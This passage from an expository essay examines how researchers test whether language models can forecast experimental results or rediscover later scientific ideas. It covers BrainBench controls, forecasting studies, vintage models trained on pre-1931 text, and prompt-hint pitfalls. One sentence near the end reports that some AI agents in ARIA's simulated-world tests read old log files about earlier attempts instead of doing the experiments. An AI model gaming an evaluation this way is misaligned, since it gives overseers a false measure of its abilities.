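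Every word from the first altered one onwards affects the score, so a model may choose correctly because the closing sentences fit the real result better, even if the result itself didn't look more likely. Luo and colleagues found abstracts where a model favoured the wrong version at the first altered word and the right one by the end of the abstract.

### What the controls rule out

A model could do well on BrainBench without predicting anything if it had already read the study, or if the writing revealed which version had been altered.

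To test the second possibility, Luo and colleagues gave the models only the sentences with altered results, without the background or methods. The models did much worse. If clumsy phrasing had been enough to identify the altered sentences, the models should still have spotted them, so clumsy phrasing can't be the whole explanation.

In another control, they replaced sentences in each abstract with sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield. Scores fell significantly, but less than they did with no context. This suggests that general text from the subfield helps a model, but not as much as the details of the particular study.

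The check for memorised text compares a model's perplexity with the output of zlib, an ordinary compression program that has no training data:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{zlib entropy}(X)}{\text{PPL}(X)}$$

A text that zlib compresses poorly but the model predicts easily has probably appeared in its training data many times. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. However, for some models, the researchers knew which scientific papers were in the training data, and those papers had much the same ratios as papers that were not. The check can therefore detect a famous speech that appeared many times in the training data but would probably miss an abstract that appeared once, which is a serious weakness. Luo and colleagues suspect that models store such papers as general patterns rather than word for word. That may be right, but a model could still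 learn a study's result from a preprint (a version posted online before publication) without memorising its wording.

They checked for leaked preprints by correlating each paper's publication date with its difficulty for the models. A paper from January 2023 is more likely than one from October to have had a preprint online before a model's training data ended, so leakage should make the January papers easier. In the three largest models, the correlation was between −0.03 and 0.03. This is good evidence against widespread leakage, although the papers span less than a year.

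The most convincing control is a set of small models trained from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, excluding preprints and the BrainBench abstracts. The smallest, with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), scored 63%, about the same as the experts. The largest, with 774 million, scored 72%. A model can therefore beat the experts without having seen the answers. The gap between 72% and the larger models' 81% could come from leakage, but size is a more likely explanation, because scores also rose with size among the small models.

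None of these controls accounts for scientists writing their abstracts after they know the result and choosing background sentences that lead up to it. An abstract that opens with two sentences about the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, will probably report that the amygdala mattered. A model could use this hint without having learned anything about how fear works. Removing the background doesn't show whether the model relied on such hints, because it also removes the description of the experiment. It would be better to give the model a plan that the researchers wrote before they had any data.

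Another objection, made in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), is that the test is too easy, because even a fine-tuned model (one trained further on a particular kind of data) with seven billion parameters scores above 80%. This shows that the task is easy for small language models, though it clearly isn't easy for neuroscientists. We would expect that difference if the abstracts contained hints that models detect better than experts do.

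### Predicting how people will respond

In survey experiments, testers can show a model the material that participants saw, which avoids the problem of hindsight in a paper's abstract. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues did this with GPT-4 in a working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. Ashwini Ashokkumar, a psychologist at Harvard, led the final version, which appeared in *Nature* in 2026. It covers 70 survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. The original researchers had registered their plans in advance.

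The team prompted GPT-4 to simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond in each condition of an experiment, then compared the responses across conditions. If simulated support for a policy is 52% without a message and 55% with it, the predicted effect of the message is three percentage points.

These predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, at 0.85 in the working paper, which used a slightly different set of 476 effects. The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted online by the time GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't just remembering results. The working paper described GPT-4 as equalling or surpassing human forecasters, but the *Nature* version claims only that its accuracy was similar to that of pooled human forecasts.

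GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the size of effects, which a correlation doesn't show. Suppose three messages change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a forecaster predicts 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is a perfect 1, although every prediction is twice the real effect. Someone who planned an experiment with these predictions would recruit too few participants to detect the real effects.

The correlations were lower across 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many interventions at once, but they were about as good as those of pooled expert forecasts. The correlations may be lower because the interventions in a megastudy often have the same aim, so their effects may be similar in size and hard to rank. The main archive mixes many kinds of experiment, so a model could get some of its correlation there just by distinguishing the kinds that usually have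 large effects from those that don't.

In these experiments, GPT-4 predicts what people say, after learning from a vast amount of what people have written. Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology, cautions that a system that predicts people's responses doesn't necessarily understand them. A correct prediction also doesn't show that the responses are right.

### Results that were never online

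A result kept only in private files can't have leaked into a model's training data. Wen and colleagues used such results in the last step of a study of whether models can predict which of two AI research ideas will work better. For example, a model might read descriptions of two methods for getting around a chatbot's safety rules and predict which one succeeds more often on a set of benchmarks. The descriptions contain no results.

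The main test used 1,585 pairs of ideas from published papers. At least one idea in each pair dated from after 1 June 2024, when the training data of the main model, GPT-4.1, ended. GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% without extra training. It scored 77% after fine-tuning on 6,000 earlier pairs and with help from a program that looked up older papers. On 45 harder pairs about language processing, this system scored 64.4%, and a majority vote of five experts scored 48.9%.

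Wen and colleagues describe the untuned models as no better than random guessing, which is a little harsh. They asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and marked the answer wrong if the model's two choices disagreed. A model that guessed at random each time would have scored only 25%.

Wen and colleagues then tested the system on 35 ideas from an earlier study, about half from a language model and half from human researchers. Other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours trying out each idea, and nobody had published the results. Leaving out ties gave 33 pairs, each with a new idea and an existing method. The system got 21 of the 33 right (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. Random guessing may also be the wrong baseline, because if most of the new ideas failed, always picking the existing method would have scored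 well above half.

The fall from 77% to 63.6% may be due to a harder subject rather than the loss of some advantage that published papers give. All 35 ideas were about language models, and the system had already scored only 64.4% on the published language-processing pairs.

Wen and colleagues also checked for superficial cues. They had a language model suggest features that might distinguish the ideas the system preferred, such as more complex mathematics, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system scored 81.3% when the winning idea had the feature and 68.5% when it didn't. The system therefore benefits from these features, or from something that accompanies them, but it still does fairly well when the winning idea lacks them.

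Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, avoided published results by running their own experiments. They started with working programs for eight old machine learning competitions. Three language models proposed changes to the programs, wrote the code and ran it. One idea was to add a second predictor and average the two outputs, which cut the error score from 0.432 to 0.361. Of 288 ideas, 269 gave usable results. Five recent models then predicted each new score from the task, the existing program and its score, the idea and the change to the code.

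The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, had an *R*² of 0.49, so its predictions and the actual changes shared about half of their variation. The weakest, Kimi K3, had an *R*² of 0.13. The models were better at predicting whether a change would help or hurt, which they got right for 69% to 82% of the ideas. Some of these predictions may have been easier than they seem, because the team had asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, and a predictor may be able to tell when an idea's author expected it to fail. The competitions are also public and well known, so the models may have read about similar programs, though they can't have read these results.

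Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates the size of changes, the opposite of what Ashokkumar's team found in social science. For Opus 5.5, an actual change of one unit went with a predicted change of only 0.61 on average. But that is the slope of the predictions against the outcomes, and someone using the predictions needs the slope the other way round:

$$\frac{R^2}{\text{slope}} = \frac{0.49}{0.61} \approx 0.80$$

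When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one unit, the actual change averaged about 0.8, so by this measure its predictions were slightly too large. Both descriptions are correct because, when predictions are noisy, the largest values of either predictions or outcomes tend to be paired with smaller values of the other. The same calculation gives a figure below 1 for the other four models too, so the two studies may disagree less about effect sizes than they seem to.

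### How the question affects the score

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) has the least encouraging results. It contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, taken from papers published after March 2025. Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26% with web search turned off. Human experts scored about 20% on questions in their own specialities.

Both these models and the experts were much less accurate than their counterparts on BrainBench, which suggests that the questions were harder. The models' low scores don't mean that they were worse at science, since most were far newer than the ones that averaged 81.4% on BrainBench. Leakage can't explain the low scores either, since it would have raised them.

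Only 40% of the questions were multiple choice, with three or four options each. Another 32% needed an answer in the model's own words, and 28% needed a number within a range that experts had set. Someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions and got everything else wrong would score roughly 10% to 13%. The weakest model scored barely higher.

A model with the same knowledge can score very differently depending on the test format. Suppose a model can tell whether an effect is positive or negative in 80% of experiments. If it has to choose between a real abstract and one with the direction reversed, it scores 80%. If it instead has to give the size of the effect, and its estimate falls in the accepted range a quarter of the time when it has the direction right, it scores 0.80 × 0.25, or 20%.

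Recognising a result is easier than producing one. When Sehwag and colleagues rewrote their multiple-choice questions without the options, nearly all the models were less accurate on the same experiments.

| Study | What the system had to do | Score from guessing | Models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Pick the real abstract from two | 50% | 81.4% on average | 63.4% |
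| Hewitt and colleagues | Simulate survey responses | correlation of 0 | correlation of 0.85 | equal or lower |
| Wen and colleagues, 45 harder pairs | Pick the better of two ideas | 50% at most | 64.4% after fine-tuning | 48.9% |
| Bansal and colleagues | Predict a program's new score | *R*² of 0 | *R*² of 0.13 to 0.49 | – |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Choose an option, write an answer or give a number | about 10–13% | 14–26% | about 20% |

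But the number of options doesn't fully explain the differences in scores. Like BrainBench, Wen and colleagues used a choice between two, and untuned models did badly. Their descriptions came from separate sources and left out all results, while the two BrainBench abstracts are almost identical and include everything the scientists wrote around the finding. The tests also cover different fields, and scores can vary by field. In SciPredict, the experts scored 26% in physics and 9% in chemistry.

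The studies also disagree about whether a model's confidence predicts its accuracy. In SciPredict, models rated their confidence from 1 to 5, but the ratings were only weakly related to accuracy. Even the answers they rated highly were right only around 20% of the time. Experts were much better at judging what they could predict. They got about 5% right when they thought a question was impossible to answer without running the experiment, and about 80% when they thought it was very feasible. BrainBench instead measured confidence by the gap between two perplexities, which is calculated from the model's probabilities. Those probabilities can help predict a model's errors even when its stated confidence doesn't. Many companies don't give outsiders access to them, which is why Sehwag and colleagues had to ask the models for ratings.

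The hardest format is probably the closest to what researchers face when they plan experiments, because they rarely have just two possible results to choose between, one of which is sure to be correct.

### Comparing results from before and after the cut-off date

If a model succeeds by remembering its training data, it should do worse on events that happened after that data ended. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (Siu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used this to test six open models on drug targets, the proteins that drugs act on. For each disease and year from 2021 to 2026, a model had to rank proteins by how likely they were to enter their first clinical trial for that disease. Each list included ten proteins that did not enter such a trial for every one that did.

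The team measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a protein that entered a trial above one that didn't. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Given only descriptions of the protein and disease, the models scored 0.73 to 0.77 for years before their cut-off dates and 0.72 to 0.77 for years after. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the drop was at most 0.035 for any model, so memory of the trials can explain only a small part of the score.

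A simple baseline makes this apparent forecasting less impressive. Siu and colleagues also ranked the same proteins without a language model, by counting how many related diseases each had already been in trials for, and this ranking scored 0.754. The models had apparently learned something about which proteins companies like to test, but the count contains about as much information.

Siu and colleagues also gave the models evidence from a date-stamped network of biomedical facts. Facts from before the year in question helped very little. With the newest version of the network, five of the six models rose well above the baseline, and the best reached 0.94, because that version usually contained the trial the model was supposed to predict. A careless researcher could easily have reported that score as foresight. A model's cut-off date doesn't prevent this mistake if the model is given later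 documents during the test.

The comparison is a useful control because it uses the same model on both sides of its cut-off date. However, four of the six models have only approximate cut-off dates, and companies sometimes announce their plans before they register a trial. As in the COVID-19 test, the answer key also records what entered trials, not what worked.

### What a correct prediction shows

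BrainBench has a better answer key than the Berkeley materials test, because it uses measured results, though only those of single studies that may not replicate. But its models did much less of the work of discovery. The Berkeley system picked 50 materials out of thousands. In BrainBench, scientists had already chosen the question, designed the experiment and run it, and the testers had reduced the possible results to two. A system that picks the right one has made a good prediction, but it hasn't discovered anything. (One could alter the conclusion of an ethics paper in the same way, but the real version would only show what its author had argued.)

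There is also a tension between predicting a result and that result being new. In information theory, the surprise of an event with probability *p* is

$$-\log_2 p \text{ bits}$$

A result to which a model assigns 95% probability carries about 0.07 bits of surprise, and one to which it assigns 5% carries about 4.3. Perplexity is calculated from the same quantity, averaged over the tokens of a text. A test that rewards low perplexity therefore gives credit for the results that fit best with what scientists had already written. Luo and colleagues note that a result a model predicts with high confidence "might be viewed as an incremental advance". If a finding overturned a field, the model would probably choose the wrong abstract on BrainBench, because the altered version would have lower perplexity.

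A model can also be wrong because it lacks information about the subject or because the study's result was a fluke, so its errors don't all mark breakthroughs. But Luo and colleagues suggest that when a model's prediction contradicts the scientists' own, the disagreement may point to a gap or mistake in the literature, and running the study could then lead to something important.

A result that can be predicted from the literature is not necessarily trivial. Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis was new even though it followed from published articles. The most interesting BrainBench items would be those that models get right and experts get wrong, since the literature may support a conclusion that specialists have missed. The low correlation between what models and experts find difficult suggests that such items exist. But researchers had already decided that each experiment was worth running before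 any model saw it.

The machine-learning study comes closer to discovery because language models proposed the ideas as well as predicting their results. Using a simple statistical model, Bansal and colleagues estimate that the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would improve on the average idea by about 70% as much as the best available idea would. A system that could propose many ideas and choose among them this well would be useful even though it often gets individual results wrong. The team could measure that usefulness because they could run each idea's code and see its score.

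## Asking models trained on old text to rediscover later ideas

In most of the tests so far, the testers gave the system a large part of the answer. BrainBench supplied both possible results, and the Berkeley ranking started from a property and a list of formulae. In a rediscovery test, a system with an early cut-off date has to produce an idea that people reached later. This is closer to what a test of moral novelty requires, because someone looking for a new moral claim has no list of candidates to give the system.

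Tests of rediscovery usually use a vintage model, which is a language model trained from scratch only on text from before a historical date. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans suggested training one on text up to 1989 and asking it to reinvent the web, quantum computing, blockchains, behavioural economics and transformers, the network design behind today's language models. A more ambitious version would stop at 1600 and ask for Newton's laws, evolution and probability theory.

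His list for 1989 also shows how easily a tester can choose the wrong date. David Deutsch described a universal quantum computer in 1985, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a founding paper of behavioural economics in 1979. The training data of a model with a 1989 cut-off could therefore include both ideas.

In 2025 Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested testing models on a recent discovery they shouldn't know about yet, to see whether they start asking the right questions. The best-known version of the idea came from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. In February 2026 he asked whether a model with a 1911 cut-off could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity as curved space and time that Einstein completed in 1915.

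### How talkie was built

In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie, which *Introducing talkie* (2026) describes as the largest vintage model they know of. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. The team chose that date because works up to the end of 1930 are out of copyright in the United States. Talkie can't be used for Hassabis's test because its training data covers fifteen years of writing about general relativity. The team suggests later targets, including Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but has not reported trying them. People had been building experimental helicopters since 1907, so a tester would have to decide which part of Sikorsky's patent was new.

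Old text is hard to use because software has to transcribe it from scanned pages and makes many mistakes. In the team's experiments, a model trained on such text reached 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple clean-up rules raised that to 70%. Newer transcription software is more accurate, but the team found that it sometimes inserts modern facts.

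There is also too little old text. Evans estimates that a strong model might need 50 trillion words, and talkie's 260 billion tokens would be about half a percent of that even if every token were a whole word. He suggests training a weak model on clean old text, having it paraphrase real documents, and training a better model on the enlarged collection. The paraphrases would provide more text without introducing later knowledge, but they wouldn't add any new facts from the period.

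After its first training, talkie could only continue a text. To make it answer questions, the team trained it on pairs of instructions and answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. The team then trained it on new prompts, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model from Anthropic, scoring its answers. Its average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, the team trained it on selected conversations between talkie and another modern model, Claude Opus 4.6.

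Two other projects have earlier cut-off dates. Ranke-4B, by a team of economic historians, is a family of models with four billion parameters each, trained on 80 billion tokens, with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946. A family like this would let testers compare models from just before and just after an idea appeared. The other is TypewriterLM, which Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained on 54 billion tokens of English, almost all from digitised library books. (This is a different Luo from the one behind BrainBench.)

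Xiaoxi Luo and colleagues also tried to keep modern language out of the conversational training. They accepted an answer only if its words came from a passage written before 1914, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "this". But they still used modern models to prepare the data. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand answers, which people then checked, and a language model judged which of the later question-answer pairs to keep.

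### Surprise at later events

Levine and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how well talkie anticipates the future. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and calculated how surprising each one was to the model. Their measure is bits per byte:

$$\text{BPB}(X) = \frac{-\ln p(X)}{\ln 2 \times \text{length of } X \text{ in bytes}}$$

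Here *p*(*X*) is the probability that the model gives to the whole description, and a byte is roughly one letter. Perplexity averages over tokens, so it is hard to compare between models that divide words differently. Counting bytes avoids this problem. If a 100-byte description goes from 1.2 to 1.4 bits per byte, its total surprise rises by 20 bits, so the model gives it a probability about a million (2²⁰) times lower.

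Surprise rose after the cut-off date, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Much of this rise could come from new vocabulary rather than from foresight fading with distance. A description of a moon landing or a computer company contains terms that nobody used in 1930. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) measured this effect in small models trained on Polish text from 1800 to 1918. In matched sentences, the largest model's surprise was about 3.1 bits per byte higher for words from after 1918 than for words from the period. Two modern Polish models showed no such gap.

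Xiaoxi Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, using a modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, as a control. Vintage models assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cut-off dates, while Llama's probabilities stayed comparatively flat. The drop therefore can't be explained just by later events being harder for every model to predict. But the researchers included the year in the text they scored, so a 1913 model may have assigned a low probability partly because of the digits "1969". These measurements are good evidence that the cut-off dates have an effect. They are much weaker evidence about whether a model could have predicted an event, and they don't test whether it could have had a new idea.

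### Python and the modern twin

The talkie team also tested whether models that had never read about digital computers could write Python programs. They put a few example programs in the prompt and counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts worked. Models trained on old text did much worse than models trained on the web, though they slowly improved with size. The old-text models' only correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples.

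In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. The model copied the first function and changed one character, a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some grasp of inverse functions, and it may, but the rest of the answer was already in the prompt.

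The 100 attempts also flatter the score. If each attempt has a probability *p* of being right, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 63%. Allowing many attempts does little harm in a programming test, because running the code identifies the one that works. With a new theory of gravity, someone would have to pick the good attempt out of a hundred, and that person would already know what the theory should look like.

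For comparison, the team trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing, but on web text. On average, talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, although the two were similar at basic language understanding and numeracy. When the team removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, the gap roughly halved. The team suspects that transcription errors and the mix of subjects explain much of the rest.

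A twin could also be useful in a rediscovery test. Its training text includes the later idea, so its success would not count as discovery. But if it failed, that would show that a model of that size can't state the idea clearly even after training on it, so it would be unreasonable to expect the idea from the vintage model.

Levine and colleagues hoped to release a larger model, about as capable as GPT-3 (2020), in summer 2026, but it doesn't seem to have appeared. The group's list of released models, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, includes only versions with 13 billion parameters, and there is no known test of a larger one. The team expects even a model trained on more than a trillion tokens of old text to match only GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. A failure at that scale would therefore be weak evidence about what today's systems could do with the same knowledge.

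### Later facts in old text

A user asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936 and which laws he signed. The answer named Franklin Roosevelt, who took office more than two years after the cut-off date, and listed several New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version could also give details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The team had used a filter to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but the filter clearly missed some.

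Library records can carry the wrong date, and an old book can have a new introduction or footnotes, so a date search isn't enough to exclude later text. In his audit of the Polish collection, Kocur checked documents from outside the Polish digital libraries and found 13 scans from a lending collection of modern editions still in copyright. The date field had flagged none of them. Searching the text for later years can wrongly flag old documents. One encyclopedia seemed to mention 1989 because the software had misread 1289, and a document from 1908 described a loan that would run until 1968.

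Kocur estimates that, after filtering, between 0.04% and 0.38% of his collection still comes from after 1918. This makes the collection very clean, and most of the later text is harmless material such as translations of novels. But in a collection the size of talkie's, 0.04% would be 104 million tokens, or roughly a thousand books, and a single page is enough to explain the main idea of relativity.

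Evans points out another kind of leakage that no filter can remove. What survives from the past depends on what later people cared about, which he calls a "shadow of the future". Libraries may have preserved the papers that led to relativity more carefully than the dead ends that looked just as promising at the time. A model trained on the surviving papers would then get hints about which ideas succeeded.

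Modern ideas can also enter through the conversational training. A modern judge has information about what happened later, and it can reward an answer for sounding sensible to a modern reader. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this training shaped talkie's behaviour (a smaller version spoke in lists afterwards), and it may have changed the model's values as well as its style. Testers could avoid the problem by using the model from before this training, but they would have to phrase every question as a text to continue.

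### Looking for relativity before 1900

Michael Hla has already tried a version of the relativity test in his project Machina Mirabilis, which used a model trained on text from before 1900 to look for relativity and quantum physics. Berecki, in *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina* ("No Artificial Einstein"), judges the attempt unsuccessful. He grants that machines can produce many hypotheses, but thinks people still have the "scientific taste" to tell a meaningful idea from computer nonsense.

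The failure is unsurprising, given how weak the model is. Xiaoxi Luo and colleagues tested Hla's model, which they list as GPT-1900, and several others on two sets of school science questions. Most of the questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
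| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

On the harder questions, Hla's model did no better than guessing. Some questions mention things that nobody knew in 1900, which makes the test unfair, but a model this weak has little chance of reconstructing relativity by reasoning anyway. Its failure doesn't show that relativity couldn't have been worked out from what people knew at the time.

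### Zahavy's argument about Einstein

In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues that making language models larger won't help. Zahavy uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction applies a rule to a case to get a result. For example, rain wets the street and it rained, so the street is wet. Induction infers the rule from many cases and their results. Abduction starts from a surprising result and proposes an explanation, as when someone sees a wet street and supposes that it rained. The explanation may be wrong, since a cleaning lorry could also have wet the street.

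Zahavy argues that neither induction nor deduction could have produced general relativity. Induction needs data that contradict the old theory, and there were hardly any. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall at the same rate, as Newton's theory requires. One known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain by proposing an unseen planet, Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and adding a planet would have been simpler than replacing the geometry of space.

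Zahavy grants that a modern language model could plausibly deduce general relativity if it started from the assumptions Einstein held by 1915. Such a model might even have saved Einstein time. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations failed to reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. The mistake delayed them by two years.

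Zahavy thinks the models can't find the premises. In 1907 Einstein realized that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. In a closed lift accelerating through empty space, dropped objects would seem to fall exactly as they do on Earth, and Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity were locally the same thing. Zahavy believes Einstein reached this conclusion by imagining physical sensations. A language model has only text, so Zahavy calls it "structurally incapable" of this step. He proposes giving AI systems simulated environments in which they can act, so that they could try out situations like these and observe the results.

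No direct reply to the paper seems to have appeared, but its argument has gaps. It includes no experiment, and its evidence about how Einstein thought comes largely from Einstein, who reported that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. Even if he was right about himself, the same idea might also be reached through words. The observation that all bodies fall alike had been in books for centuries, and Einstein's lift thought experiment is easy to describe in words.

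Zahavy's own example of abduction also weakens his claim that models can't do it. He says that ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, requires abduction because the solver has to infer a hidden rule from two to five examples. According to the foundation that runs the benchmark, by July 2026 the best models were solving nearly all the puzzles in its original version. Zahavy anticipates part of this objection by saying that the puzzles leave out physical sensation. But that narrows his claim to saying that relativity needed a special kind of abduction, and he has one historical case to support that.

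He is more convincing about the lack of an error signal. Training a system to predict existing text would not obviously lead it to replace a theory that everybody's measurements support. This fits the earlier finding that tests based on perplexity favour results close to what scientists have already written.

His account also weakens the test that Hassabis proposed. Einstein published the link between acceleration and gravity in a review article in 1907, so a model with a 1911 cut-off date could have read it. It would have got the hard step from the library, and most of the remaining work would be the mathematics that Zahavy already thinks models could do. To find out whether a model can make the jump, the cut-off date would have to fall before 1907. (A model trained only on English might miss the article anyway, since Einstein wrote it in German.)

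Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences, but he suggests that strong intuitions also drive discoveries in other fields before anyone can put them into words. One of his examples is the anger behind Marx's analysis of capital. Someone who thinks moral ideas begin in indignation could make the same argument about ethics.

### Hints in the prompt

A tester has to prompt the model, and the wording of the prompt can reveal most of the discovery. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light along two perpendicular paths to look for a difference in travel time. Physicists expected a difference if the Earth moved through the ether, the medium in which they thought light travelled, but Michelson and Morley did not find it. Zahavy summarizes the experiment as having shattered belief in the ether and found exactly what Einstein later assumed, that light always travels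 at the same speed.

Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists at the time, including Michelson, still believed in the ether and supposed that something was hiding its effects. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that moving objects shorten in the direction of travel, just enough to cancel the expected signal.

Suppose a tester writes, "Experiments show that light travels at the same speed for every observer. What does this imply about time?" The first sentence presents one of Einstein's two assumptions as an established fact, and the second points the model to time, so much of the remaining work is algebra. A fairer prompt would report that the Michelson-Morley experiment found no fringe shift of the expected size, without questioning the ether's existence. The model would then have to choose between Einstein's solution and Lorentz's, as physicists did.

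Evans suggests asking whether a model can fill in the blanks when it gets hints towards an insight. Testers could measure how much help they give by adding the hints one at a time and recording when the idea appears. A second prompt, favouring Lorentz just as strongly, would show whether the model was reasoning about the evidence or agreeing with whatever the tester seemed to want.

Whoever writes the prompt chooses the problem, even if the wording is neutral. In Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* ("Will AI Achieve a Breakthrough in Physics?"), the physicist Suvrat Raju says that current models lack the taste to choose a question worth asking. The same article describes an OpenAI model that solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems. In some cases where its solution differed from the experts', the experts checked their work and found that they had made mistakes.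 A system can evidently be excellent at solving problems that people set for it, and a rediscovery test that states the problem mainly measures that ability.

*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, tests modern models instead of weaker ones trained on old text. It rewrites landmark discoveries as conceptual puzzles without the usual technical terms, so that a model can't find the answer just by recognising the vocabulary. But a model could still recognise the structure of a famous problem. Whoever writes the puzzle also knows the solution, so their choice of which details to keep can be a hint.

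### Reading the answer into the output

Vague answers are hard to score. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that when someone asked talkie whether there would be a second world war, the answer was no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". A warning about smouldering animosities followed, with possible flashpoints between China and Japan and between Italy and Yugoslavia.

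A strict judge would mark this wrong, but a generous one could point out that Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and that Italy joined the invasion of Yugoslavia in 1941. Both can quote the text accurately, but the generous judge knows from hindsight which parts to quote. If the war had never come, the opening sentence would now look right. Talkie had also learned some facts about the war through leakage, so even the flashpoints aren't clear evidence of foresight.

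Other answers are easier to score. When asked about 2026, talkie described steamships connecting London and New York in ten days. Fast liners already crossed the Atlantic in five or six days in 1930, so the model was probably repeating much older books rather than extending the trends of its own time.

The same thing can happen with a theory. If a model trained on text from before 1900 wrote that time and motion are closely connected, a physicist today might see the beginnings of relativity in a sentence that a reader from 1890 would have found ordinary. Testers can reduce the problem by deciding in advance what an answer must contain, and by mixing the model's answers with others so that judges don't know which ones the model wrote.

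Physics offers a better remedy because its theories can produce numbers. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) distinguishes between explaining a known result and predicting a new one. General relativity accounted for the drift in Mercury's orbit, about 43 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Astronomers had known about the drift for decades, so this was an explanation, but a very good one because Einstein had not adjusted the theory to fit it. The theory also predicted that starlight passing near the Sun would bend twice as much as a Newtonian estimate gives, and astronomers set out to test this during a solar eclipse in 1919.

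Testers could score a vintage model without interpreting its prose by asking it how much the Sun bends starlight and leaving the figure out of the prompt. Einstein published roughly the Newtonian value in 1911, so a model with Hassabis's cut-off date might copy it. The doubled value, about 1.75 arcseconds, came only with general relativity. If that number hadn't leaked to the model, deriving it from the model's own equations would be impressive, even though the testers already knew the answer.

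Another option is to test agents on invented rules instead of historical discoveries. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, tests AI agents in simulated worlds whose hidden rules they must work out by experiment. No old book contains these rules, and the testers know exactly what they are. Leakage still occurred in early runs, when old log files were visible and some agents tried to read about previous attempts instead of doing the experiments. Deleting the logs fixes that, and the method works well for physics. In ethics, a simulated world with hidden moral rules would only test whether a system could work out the opinions of the world's designers.

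## Attempts to run the test on moral text

Old moral writing has an advantage over a simulated world, because the testers didn't design it. Sermons, court rulings and novels usually have dates, so researchers can divide them at a cut-off, as the Berkeley team did with its abstracts. Several groups have measured moral change in dated text. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) went further in *ProgressGym* and scored systems on how well they matched the values of later centuries.

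### Measuring moral change with word embeddings

*Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) uses word embeddings that give each word a separate vector for each decade. "Slavery" has one vector for the 1850s and another for the 1950s, so the researchers could track how the word moved relative to moral vocabulary.

That vocabulary comes from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, a list of words for virtues and vices that psychologists compiled. For each decade, the method averages the vectors of the words in a category, such as virtue or vice, and finds which average a concept is closest to. It does this at three levels, to classify whether the concept is morally relevant, whether it is good or bad, and which kind of virtue or vice it resembles. "Democracy" moved towards virtue over the two centuries, while "slavery" moved towards vice, with a drop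 around the 1860s, the decade of the American Civil War.

Leach, Kitchin and Sutton (2023), in *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment*, asked whether writers had come to express more concern for others. They chose 84 words in six groups: family, ingroup ("neighbour"), outgroup ("foreigner"), marginalised people ("pauper"), animals and the environment. For each word *e* in each decade, they calculated

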